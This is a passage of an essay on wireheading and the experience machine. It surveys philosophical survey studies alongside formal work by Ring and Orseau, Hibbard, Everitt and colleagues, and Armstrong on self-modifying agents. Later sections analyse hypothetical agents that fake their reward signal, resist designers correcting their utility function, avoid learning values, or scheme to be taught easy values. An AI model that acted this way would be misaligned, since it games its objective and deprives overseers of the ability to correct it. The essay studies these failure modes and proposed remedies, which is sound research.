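So far the agents have had nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau next put each agent's program inside the environment, where other things can alter or delete it. They also defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its program is still the original, and 0 otherwise.

They then considered a simple case in which the reward agent's program can change in only one way. Something in the environment may replace it with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to give a reward of 0. As long as the original program is running, it can set its reward to 1. The optimal reward agent therefore gets 1 exactly when its program is intact, and so does the survival agent. Since the two agents also look equally far ahead, they behave in the same way.

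Suppose the reward agent plans 100 steps ahead and someone is going to delete it after step 20. It collects a total reward of 20 if it ignores the threat, and 100 if it can prevent the deletion while the box keeps its reward at 1 per step. The agent no longer needs the world as a source of reward, but it still has to watch for danger. The rats that starved at the lever lost all the stimulation they could have had later, so they were poor reward-maximisers over any long period.

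A person who took the happiness pill and wanted as much future pleasure as possible would likewise have reason to eat well, lock the door and protect the supply of pills. They would lie on a sofa and ignore everything, as people commonly imagine, only if the pill also removed their concern for the future or if nothing threatened them.

The other agents face harder choices. The goal-seeking agent might first find a safe place by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box, or it might pursue its goal in the real world. The prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to avoid danger, but looking leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, because a damaged program could not keep learning, but survival alone is not enough for it.

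### Hibbard's answer

Three of the four agents use the box because it can give them what their utility functions measure. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed an agent with a different kind of utility function. The agent first uses its actions and observations to build a model of the world, then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model.

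He arrived at the idea by thinking about his own motives. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident they were in the kitchen. He couldn't hear them, so he believed they were resting, and he judged them reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs as his model represented them, not about any sight or sound he was receiving, so he would avoid delusions that stopped him from knowing how they were. He could still watch a film, because he knew it was make-believe and did not use it to update his beliefs about the real world.

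One of his two worked examples amounts to guessing the state of a hidden switch, which the agent sees on a display. The switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time its previous action correctly predicted the position. It can be certain on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875.

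The agent can also control what the display shows. If it did, it would lose track of the real switch and could only guess, scoring 0.5 on average. If its utility depended on the display instead, it could fix the display at "on", always predict "on" and score 1.

| What the utility function measures | Average with an honest display | Average with a fixed display |
|---|---|---|
| The display | 0.875 | 1 |
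| The switch in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent in the bottom row leaves the display alone. It avoids the box only because it needs information to make good predictions, and it has no separate dislike of being deceived. Hibbard acknowledges that in a completely predictable environment, an agent that had already learned how the environment worked would place no higher value on further observations. Yudkowsky's objection to the holodeck would still apply there, so Hibbard's agent does not capture everything that people who refuse the experience machine care about.

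Hibbard used two examples to show that such agents can avoid deluding themselves, but he says he did not prove this for a broad class of agents. He did prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent would not replace its own utility function.

### Why Hibbard is not a methamphetamine addict

In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard used his theory to explain why he does not become addicted to methamphetamine. His model of the world predicts that addiction would change his motives, and that he would no longer value his health or his relationships with his wife and other people close to him. Addiction would therefore harm things he cares about now.

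This account clearly explains one kind of refusal without requiring Hibbard to believe that the drug would feel bad. But it relies on current-preference evaluation. If he used the same accurate model with future-preference evaluation, the life of an addict who could always get the drug and wanted nothing else might score very highly. He refuses because his utility depends on the world and because he judges the future by his present motives.

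Tomasik (2014) comes close to saying that the second condition is enough. He suggests, only as a rough idea, that wireheading agents judge an action by the utility function they will have after taking it, while other agents use the one they have before. The reward agent is a counterexample, because it judges the delusion box by its existing goal of receiving high rewards and still uses the box.

Tomasik's account of the experience machine is more convincing. He imagines a machine that would make its user believe that they, their family and the world were all perfectly happy. Suppose a mother's utility is her own happiness plus half the happiness of each of her two children. Outside the machine she has 6 and each child has 7, so her utility is 13. If she plugs in, her happiness rises to 10 but each child's falls to 2, so her utility is 12. Once inside, she would believe that everyone had 10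 and that her utility was 20, but she decides using her present beliefs, so she refuses. But if each child's happiness fell only to 4, her utility would be 14 and she would plug in.

### The need for an accurate model

Hibbard's approach works only if the agent's model is accurate. He gives the example that if he mistakes a pistol on a table for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. He points out that an agent with a model this bad would fail in much simpler ways than wireheading.

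A smaller error could still bring wireheading back. The designer does not know what the agent's model of the world will look like, so the utility function has to begin as a description that the agent matches to something in the model. One of Hibbard's examples is a function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If the agent matched "healthy" to an entry in Smith's medical records, it could get full utility by editing the entry. This might be its only mistake, even if it understood hospitals and computers perfectly well.

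A reward agent doesn't need to identify John Smith, since it only has to read a number. This makes it easier to build, but also makes the box attractive to it. Hibbard's agent avoids the box if it has correctly identified what its utility function refers to. He thinks designers can usually describe the physical world well enough for this, but says the method would not work in an arbitrary environment they knew nothing about.

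People depend on their models in the same way. A mother may refuse the happiness pill because she wants to look after her children. But if she is already in an experience machine and doesn't know it, the children she sees are simulated, and refusing the pill does nothing for the real ones.

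## 2010 to 2026: Experiments on who refuses and why

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard, then a philosophy graduate student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, questioned whether people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because they value reality. People who refuse usually assume they are not already in one, so he asked undergraduates to drop that assumption.

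His students, who had not studied philosophy, imagined a visitor telling them that their whole life so far had been a computer program. In the wording quoted in a blog post, *a response to experience machine* (2022), the visitor apologises and explains, "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." The student can go back to real life or stay connected, in which case the staff will erase the student's memory of the conversation.

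De Brigard varied what the students learned about that real life, and gave each of the three main versions to 24 of them. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported these results:

| What the students learned about their real life | Left the machine | Stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

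Half of the students chose to stay, although leaving would have given them a real and very comfortable life in Monaco. If they had cared most about reality, nearly all of them should have left. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is virtual. In another version, the visitor added that the student's real life was nothing like the one they had known, and 59% chose to stay.

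The prison result is less informative, because someone who values reality highly might still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only this result, which makes the reversal look much more dramatic than it was. The samples were also small. With 24 students, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and the results for Monaco and an unspecified life differ by a single student.

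### Status quo bias

De Brigard attributed his results to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer an option because it is how things already are. The philosopher Dan Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013) describes evidence for this bias from outside philosophy. In one experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a survey, then let them swap. About half should have swapped if owning an item made no difference, but only about 10% did. In another study, electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% preferred whichever combination the researchers had labelled as their current one, and only 6% wanted the combination that another group of customers already had.

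Weijers links such results to the finding that people give a possible gain only about half as much weight as an equal loss. This could keep someone out of the machine or, if they were already in it, keep them there. In the numerical example at the start, the pill adds 4 units of pleasure and removes 6 of achievement, so a chooser refuses it if her weight on pleasure is below 0.6. If she counts losses twice, she refuses whenever the weight is below 0.75. If she is already on the pill and it hasn't changed her weights, she would lose 4 units of pleasure by stopping. She counts that loss twice too, so she continues whenever the weight is above about 0.43. With a weight between about 0.43 and 0.75, she would refuse the pill if she weren't on it and continue if she were.

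But people can have good reasons to stay where they are. Weijers tells a story about someone who learns at a conference that she lives in a machine, and then visits reality. She finds that most of her friends and relatives are in machines of their own or don't exist. Her father is there, but after a few conversations she realises that he is not the person she knows as Dad. In Weijers's experience, far more people choose the machine after hearing this story than after hearing Nozick's. They may be thinking of the family she would lose, and it seems wrong to call that concern an irrational preference for the status quo.

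The philosopher Basil Smith criticised De Brigard's study on similar grounds in 2011. He surveyed a more varied group of people in two countries and emphasised that they would have to start a new life in reality. 71% chose to stay in the machine. The result suggests that De Brigard's students were not unusual, but it doesn't show whether people stayed out of habit or love.

### Imaginative resistance

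Weijers also ran the study in which 84% refused Nozick's original offer, published as *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013, in print 2014). In August 2012 he handed out survey sheets in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each sheet contained one of seven scenarios and asked for a choice and a reason. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 offer, 66 refused it. The philosophy and marketing students did not differ significantly.

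Weijers then classed 34% of the refusals as imaginative resistance, which means failing to accept some part of the story even for the sake of argument. For example, a student might refuse because the machine might break down, even though Nozick stipulated that it works. Weijers attributed another 10% to overactive imagination, meaning that students had added something to the story, such as a frightening machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some of these students called the machine "unnatural", which is close to one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

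These figures limit how much imaginative resistance can explain. It affected about 22 of the 66 refusals. If all 22 students would have accepted the machine once they fully believed in it, 44 of the 79 would still have refused, or 56%. If we exclude those 22 students, 44 of the remaining 57 refused, or 77%. The true refusal rate probably lies between these figures, because a student who mentions breakdowns may also dislike the idea of an unreal life. Weijers acknowledges that people's stated reasons may not be what moved them, so his categories are only indirect evidence of why students answered as they did.

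### A stranger called Boris

To avoid these problems, Weijers settled on a scenario about a stranger called Boris, who has just discovered that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine without noticing the switches. Boris must now choose one of them for good, and will not remember choosing. Respondents imagine that they have tried such a machine and found life in it vastly more enjoyable. They have to say which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and everyone else.

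Of the 77 students who read this version, 55% chose the machine. Weijers had also tested intermediate versions, and his slides for a 2018 talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, divide the increase into steps. The two middle percentages below come from adding up those steps.

| Offer | What changed | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 offer | | 16% |
| A reworded offer to the respondent | Fewer irrelevant factors | About 32% |
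| An offer to a stranger | The respondent chooses for someone else | About 44% |
| The offer to Boris | He has already lived half his life in a machine | 55% |

By this reckoning, status quo bias accounts for about 12 points, the change in the bottom row. That figure is uncertain because the last version also gave respondents a new reason to choose the machine, by adding that nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in it and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones in reality. The effect of asking about a stranger instead of oneself is just as hard to interpret. It removes respondents' fear of giving up their own lives, but also their attachment to particular people and projects, which may be what they value.

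Weijers concluded that the best available version of the experiment gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being. That conclusion seems too neutral. If hedonism were obviously right about Boris, nearly everyone should have chosen the machine for him, yet 45% chose a less enjoyable life in reality. Nozick expected most people to choose reality, but most did not once the experiment was changed.

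In 2018 Weijers examined the role of relationships in the choice. He recruited adults in the United States through an online labour market and asked what would be best for them personally. The machine would give them a vastly more enjoyable life, free of health problems, but everyone they met there would be simulated. Of 140 people, 42% said they should enter. He gave another 101 people the same offer but added that all their family and friends had decided to enter machines of their own. Participants would no longer be able to contact them anywhere, although the machine would provide enhanced versions of them. In this group, 68% said they should enter.

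Weijers took this to mean that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable to people. But the change also makes reality lonelier, so it would also persuade someone who cares only about pleasure. The result does show that many people who refuse the ordinary offer would give up reality under some conditions.

In Weijers's data on the ordinary version, people were more likely to enter if they were interested in virtual reality, disliked questions with many possible answers or had often felt depressed during the past week. The last result fits the British poll, where the people most keen on a happiness drug were also less happy. Weijers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

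### When the machine becomes a pill

In Hindriks and Douven's study, 29% of participants accepted the experience machine and 53% accepted a mood pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the pill was more popular because taking a pill is more familiar than entering a machine, and because this pill does not cut the taker off from the world.

The other 47% may have refused the pill because they wanted their feelings to fit their circumstances. A wish for contact with reality cannot explain their refusal, because the pill would not change what they knew. A widow who took it would know that her husband was dead, but she might feel cheerful at his funeral. Hindriks and Douven also asked about a pill that would improve a person's overall functioning. That pill avoids the problem of unfitting feelings, because it helps people do what they already want to do, and any extra happiness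 comes from doing it.

People may also refuse because they regard their moods as part of who they are. In experiments published in 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked healthy young adults about drugs that would enhance various traits. The participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to the self, such as being at ease in company, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. They became less reluctant when an advertisement presented the drug as enabling them to be who they already were. If the same is true of happiness, a person who very much wants to be happier could still refuse a mood pill, and describing the pill differently could change their mind.

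### Whether philosophers judge better

The philosopher Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers are better than other people at ignoring irrelevant details in thought experiments. Defenders of Nozick can argue that they should be, because they have more practice, and that surveys of first-year students are therefore beside the point. Löhr gave several versions of the machine to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers, including one who objected that his girlfriend would be sad, showed imaginative resistance or overactive imagination, compared with 39% of the others.

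Some of what Löhr counted as inconsistency may be reasonable. A father can refuse the machine because his children need him and still advise a stranger with no children to enter. The written reasons are harder to excuse, because many of the philosophers answered a different question when they should know that this one is about their own well-being.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a large poll of academic philosophers, 13% of respondents said they would enter the experience machine and 77% said they would not. Weijers's students gave a similar result, with 16% accepting. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because most philosophers first meet the machine in textbooks that present it as a refutation of hedonism, and they may have learned the expected answer along with the question. Because the survey asked whether they would enter, they could also have said no for the sake of other people.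 Research on philosophers' judgements continues, and in July 2026 The Experimental Philosophy Blog published a call for philosophers to take part in a new study by Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe.

### Rowland's test with equal happiness

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that Weijers's results do not support hedonism. Someone can believe that reality is good for people and still choose the machine for Boris because it offers so much more pleasure. Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism and thinks many people hold it. De Brigard's results fit this view, since far more students chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

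However, that comparison does not support Rowland's view over hedonism, because a pure hedonist would also be more willing to leave for Monaco than for prison. The three students who chose prison are better evidence, because they gave up a great deal of pleasure and gained only a real life.

To find out whether people value reality at all, Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Boris's best experiences so far had been evenly divided between the machine and reality, and respondents knew that the machine would not break down. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 (90%) said Boris should choose the real life. Of the 8 who chose the machine, 7 gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

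Weijers and a colleague criticised tests of this kind in a talk, *Freebie Problem* (2018). Their objection also applies to the choice between Molly's life and Polly's, where choosing reality sacrifices nothing. Geist works this out in *Is the Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?* (2024). Let *p* be the probability that only experiences matter, *x* the value of the experiences and *y* the value that reality would add if it matters. The machine is worth *x*, and the real life is worth *x* + *y*(1 − *p*). Suppose *x* is 8, *y* is 2 and a respondent is 95% sure that only experiences matter. The real life is then worth 8.1 and the machine 8, so this near-hedonist chooses the real life, as Nozick does.

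The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Rowland should have let people answer that the two lives were equally good, and that this mistake is serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland had partly anticipated the complaint by asking respondents to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. A hedonist who was merely playing safe would not have written that. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that most people give reality some weight when they judge how well a life goes, but it doesn't show how much, since nobody had to sacrifice anything.

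Weijers's version, by contrast, has the strength of making people trade reality against pleasure. Together, the two surveys suggest that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, but that for about half of them a vastly more enjoyable life outweighs it. This is only a rough picture, because one survey used students and the other used online workers.

### Stevenson on trade-offs

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, explains the conflicting results in a similar way. Hedonists had argued that if Nozick were right, people would prefer reality in every version of the thought experiment, but they do not. Stevenson replies that respondents are calculating what a person would gain and lose in the particular case, not reporting an intuition about what is valuable.

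On this account, people's answers should change when the story changes, even if their preferences stay the same. Someone who refuses Nozick's offer and then chooses the machine for Boris need not be biased or confused, because Boris has much less to lose. If respondents are willing to trade reality against pleasure, they must care about both, which is a mistake according to prudential hedonism.

Stevenson's explanation easily accounts for the results involving prison and the loss of one's family, where the stakes change. It accounts less well for the students who stayed in the machine when Monaco was on offer, unless they were thinking of the people they would leave behind. It doesn't explain why students who merely read a tidier version of Nozick's offer accepted it about twice as often. Some of that increase probably comes from distractions in the original wording.

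Stevenson also objects that the surveys forced people to pick one of two answers, with no option to say that they didn't know or that the decision was close. If 40% of respondents are sure they want reality, 20% are sure they want the machine and the rest choose at random, about 60% will choose reality. A small change in wording could then sway the many respondents who had no firm preference.

Responses are much more lopsided when the scenario has no simulated world. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives constant pleasure, like the high from heroin, and no other experiences. Only 5.3% of participants called this a good future that we should try to bring about. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants may have imagined that such a life would be boring or disgusting, even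 though the description rules this out. They were also judging a future for everyone, so their answers are better evidence of what they think is morally desirable than of what they would choose for themselves.

### Choices with real consequences

Nobody in these studies would actually enter a machine. In *Red or Blue Pill?* (2023), the economists Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte designed an experiment in which people's answers could affect someone else. Another participant, Alex, will receive two economics books containing handwritten notes. He would prefer notes that the books' authors really wrote to him, but he can't tell these from fakes. Participants say how much of Alex's cash bonus they would give up so that he gets the real notes, both when he will find out whether his notes are real and when he won't.

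A participant who would give up $5 whether or not Alex finds out thinks that Alex is better off with the real notes regardless of what he believes. One who would give up $5 if Alex finds out and nothing if he doesn't thinks that only Alex's beliefs matter. One who would give up $5 if Alex finds out and $2 if he doesn't cares about both beliefs and reality. Arrieta reports in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* that 42% of participants treated welfare as independent of beliefs, 22% as dependent only on beliefs, and 29% as dependent on both beliefs and reality.

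About 71% gave some weight to a fact that Alex would never discover. This is stronger evidence than a hypothetical answer, and the choice didn't involve machines, breakdowns or leaving one's family. But it does not quite establish what the participants think is good for Alex. They may have felt that letting him have the fakes was dishonest whether or not it harmed him, much as people keep promises to the dead. There is also much less at stake with a handwritten note than with a lifetime of happiness, so people who would pay a few dollars for the real note might still plug in.

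In surveys about more ordinary decisions, Benjamin and his co-authors found that people usually choose what they expect to make them happier. But in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, which reports experiments on generosity and fairness, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky find that people's reports of happiness and satisfaction do not fully capture their welfare. They also find that choices can mislead, because what people prefer depends on which options they have. An economist therefore could not determine from either measure alone whether the pill would be good for someone.

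In a 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard still attributes the refusals to status quo bias and dislike of risk, and points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning in what they do there. But these users meet other real people in Second Life and can log out when they like, so they have not accepted anything like Nozick's offer.

Basil Smith doubted that surveys could settle the question, because someone filling in a form can't share the state of mind of a person who really has to decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a calm respondent may judge better than a frightened one. That is a fair reply if the aim is to find out what is good for people, but not if the aim is to predict what they would do. A student who refuses eternal bliss in a lecture hall, where the answer has no consequences, might decide differently in chronic pain, or after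 seeing friends take the pill and come back delighted. In Weijers's 2018 surveys, imagining that family and friends had already gone turned a majority against the machine into a majority for it.

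## 2015 to 2022: Proofs about agents that can change their own goals

Surveys can only suggest what people would do if they were really offered the pill, but a mathematician can work out what an ideal program would do from its definition. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues did this for agents that can replace their own utility functions. The agents all optimise perfectly and differ only in how they score the future. As a result, one seeks out a preference pill, another is indifferent to it and a third refuses it.

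### Three ways to score the future

The agent and its environment take turns, as in Ring and Orseau's model. Each action now combines an ordinary action in the world, such as a chess move, with a choice of the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. An agent that chooses its existing function again leaves itself unchanged. Every utility function assigns each history a number from 0 to 1. This number depends only on what the agent did in the world and what it observed, so self-modification does not in itself raise or lower it.

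The agents differ in whether they score later steps with their current utility function or the one they will have by then, and in whether they foresee that a modified agent will act differently.

| Agent | Utility function used to score later steps | Who it expects to choose later actions | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Itself as it is now | Seeks it |
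| Ignorant | The one it has now | Itself as it is now | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Itself as modified | Refuses it if it would make later choices worse |

Let *u*₁ be the utility function the agent starts with, *u*₂ the one it picks for the next step, and so on. Let *h*₁ be the history after one step and *h*₂ the history after two. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to utility one step later. The three agents then value an action as follows:

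Hedonistic: E[*u*₂(*h*₁) + γ*u*₃(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₄(*h*₃) + …]

Ignorant: E[*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …]

Realistic: E′[*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …]

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every history. E is the average over the futures the agent would expect if its present policy chose every later action. E′ is the average over the futures it would expect if each later action came from the policy it will have when it takes that action.

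The hedonistic agent therefore uses future-preference evaluation, and the ignorant and realistic agents use current-preference evaluation. The name "hedonistic" is a little misleading, because the agent doesn't need to care about pleasure or reward, and wants only that its later utility functions give high scores, whatever they measure. The ignorant agent makes the same mistake as Hammond's naive addict, who forecasts his later choices from his present tastes, while the realistic agent resembles Hammond's sophisticated addict.

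### What each agent does

Let *u*′ be a utility function that gives every history a score of 1. Theorem 14 in the paper shows that no policy is better, by the hedonistic agent's own measure, than one that picks *u*′ at every step, whatever it does in the world. This is because no term in the hedonistic sum can be larger than its discount weight, so the total can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that always picks *u*′ reaches this maximum with certainty.

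Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent gives exactly the same value to two policies that take the same actions in the world but make different self-modifications at one point. The agent expects its current policy to keep choosing its actions whichever modification it makes, and its utility function does not depend on modifications. It therefore predicts the same future for both policies and has no reason to either make or avoid a modification. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself in this sense. When predicting the results of a crash, an ignorant rover would account for damage to its wheels but not to its computer.

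By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal by *u*₁, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by *u*₁ in the situations that arise. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen well so far and is considering a new policy that would act badly after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, the new policy has a lower expected total than the old one. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a 1% chance of an action that loses 5 units lowers the expected total by 0.9 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.045. A perfect optimiser rejects even a loss that small, so it adopts only policies that do as well as the old one. The same argument then applies to the next step.

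The theorem allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the program run faster. It also improves on a result by Hibbard, who assumed that an agent modifies itself only if it strictly gains by doing so. That assumption would keep even an ignorant agent from damaging itself, since such an agent never expects to gain from modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show that a realistic agent is still safe.

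"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" calls the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because performance is measured by *u*₁ and a realistic agent maximises *u*₁. The theorem also shows that a long series of changes can't make the agent drift away from *u*₁.

### The chess player in numbers

The artificial chess player described earlier can submit a command that sets its utility to 1 for ever. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9, so the highest possible total utility is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If honest play gives an average utility of 0.6 a turn, its total is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

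| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of setting utility to 1 for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | About 1 |

The hedonistic player submits the command, and the ignorant player might or might not. The realistic player refuses because it foresees that it would no longer try to win after the change. If its play then earned an average of 0.1 a turn, the change would be worth about 0.1 × 10 = 1 by its present function, compared with 6 if it stayed as it is. (The change would be worth exactly 1.5 if the move made along with it still earned 0.6.) The realistic player would accept a change that sped up its calculations and raised its average to 0.65, because that would be worth 6.5.

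A person reasons like the realistic player if she refuses the happiness pill because she currently values achievement. But a realistic agent preserves whatever goal it already has (Theorem 16), so one that cares only about pleasure takes the pill, which leaves that goal unchanged.

### Why the hedonistic agent is consistent

The hedonistic player's preferences contain no contradiction, though it may seem irrational for a player built for chess to give up trying to win. A complete record of one run lists every move, every observation and every utility function the player chose. The record fixes each term in the hedonistic sum, so the sum is a single fixed function of such records. The player ranks its options by the expected value of that function, so it meets the usual conditions for consistent preferences and nobody can use it as a money pump.

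This player is also dynamically consistent. The hedonistic sum does not include *u*₁, so replacing *u*₁ does not change how the player ranks its options. After the command it uses the same sum as before and has no reason to regret or reverse its plan. The designers' choice of *u*₁ therefore had no influence on the player once it could choose other functions.

Its defect is that it ranks all actions in the world equally, because the sum now comes to 10 whatever happens on the board. In the model, only the agent can change its utility function. If someone else could change it back, actions that kept the function in place would matter again. Everitt and colleagues worry that such an agent would care only about its own survival and be hard to stop, like a much more intelligent computer virus.

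So an agent can be consistent without preserving its original goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* makes the related argument that when a rational planner abandons a goal, it does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it still has. Once the chess player no longer cares about winning, its blunders don't frustrate any of its aims. This is a good objection to the claim that every rational agent must preserve its goals, but it has less force when the agent stops to think before making the change. The realistic player still wants to win while it is deciding, so submitting the command is a bad choice by the standard it holds at that point.

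### Faking the score

The realistic chess player may still take control of its reward signal. If it alters the chess program to send a reward of 1 every turn, the result scores 10 under its current utility function, compared with 6 for honest play. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule this out, because the player would be falsifying the input to its utility function rather than changing the function itself. They use "wireheading" only for this kind of cheating.

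A designer who wants a player that keeps trying to win has to choose both a suitable way to score the future and a suitable thing to score.

| | Utility measures reward received | Utility measures games won |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Replaces its utility function | Replaces its utility function |
| Realistic | Keeps its function but fakes the reward if it can | Keeps its function and tries to win |

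Designers may not know how to write a utility function for a vague goal, such as making people happy. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* suggests using reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that a certain game position counts as a win. It should then expect a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. If it rigged its sensor to always read 1, it would expect that reward with certainty. The proposed agent may not take any action that creates such a mismatch between the reward it expects and its beliefs about the utility function. It can still learn from honest rewards, much as a person can learn that there is milk by looking in the fridge but not by holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

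The paper proves that this rule removes the incentive to fake rewards, but how to give an agent suitable initial beliefs remains an open problem. According to a footnote that applies the same distinction to Nozick's experience machine, a reward-maximising agent would plug in, but an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not. The second claim is too simple, because that agent's choice depends on how much weight its utility function gives to the user's feelings.

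### When small mistakes grow

Theorem 16 also depends on perfect optimisation. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents whose choices can each fall short of the best one by a small amount ε. They proved that after *t* steps of possible self-modification, such an agent can lose up to ε/γ^(*t* − 1) of the value it could still obtain, until it has lost everything.

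With a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 after 23 steps and about 1 after 45, and it reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67. The loss grows because a discounting agent gives little weight to the distant future. A change that would ruin everything 66 steps from now reduces the value the agent calculates today by 10 × 0.9^66, which is slightly less than 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 might therefore make that change, even though the loss will be 10 when the ruin arrives.

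Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 0.2 in total, however long it runs. It preserves its nearly correct goal because it sees every departure from that goal as a loss. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not say that a typical agent would do so badly. But real programs do not optimise perfectly, so Theorem 16 can't guarantee that they will keep their goals for long.

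An agent can also go wrong because of the evidence it uses to choose its changes. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that an agent that adopts whatever scores best on limited data can overfit, so that a change that looked like an improvement works badly in new cases.

### Resisting correction

A realistic agent defends its utility function even if the designers wrote it badly. Suppose the designers want to correct a mistake in it. Judged by its present function, the agent expects a total utility of 6 if they leave the function alone and 1 if they change it, so it would give up almost 5 to stop them. Everitt and colleagues mention two further problems. If an agent learns its values by gradually changing its utility function, a realistic agent has a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also remove a routine that makes it try unfamiliar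 actions, since trying them usually lowers its expected utility.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) examines why an agent might avoid learning values. In its example, borrowed from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard, an agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before it acts.

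If the agent does not ask, it will cause three deaths, because their expected value, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, is higher than the cake's, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it asks, it will bake a cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. When the agent scores both results by its present, evenly divided values, asking has an expected value of 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1. This is less than 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it instead scores each result by the values it would have learned, the expected value of asking is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

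Judging by present values protected the chess player from a pointless goal, but here it keeps the agent from finding out what its goal should be. Scoring by later values doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the agent can predict that the programmers will say "cake". If it asks, it bakes one cake and scores 1. If it doesn't ask, it can cause three deaths and score 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If cakes were the easier option, it would scheme to be told that cakes were right. Such an agent treats moral instruction as a preference pill and tries to be taught whatever values are easiest to satisfy.

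Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". The agent's actions must not change, on average, the probability it gives to each set of values. If the agent is certain that the programmers will say "cake", it should already believe that cake is the right answer, so it gains nothing by not asking them.

However, the average alone is not enough. Suppose the agent knows that it can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make. It expects that if it asks, the programmers will say that the harder one is right. It would then make one item and score 1, whereas without asking it would make three and score 1.5. It therefore still avoids asking, even though its overall probability for cake would stay at 0.5 either way. To prevent this, the rule has to hold for every fact the agent might learn, such as that cakes are easier to make.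 Armstrong admitted that he did not know how to build an agent that satisfies this stronger rule.

He did describe a simpler agent that is indifferent to having its values changed. Suppose a signal will switch its utility function from *u* to *v*. At the switch, the agent's total becomes

*v* − (the amount of *v* it now expects) + (the amount of *u* it would have expected if the signal had failed).

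If the agent expects to score 9 on *v* and would have expected to score 6 on *u*, its new total is *v* − 9 + 6, which it expects to equal 6. If it expects to score only 2 on *v*, the total is *v* − 2 + 6, which it again expects to equal 6. It therefore gains nothing by blocking or provoking the signal. It pursues *u* before the switch and *v* afterwards.

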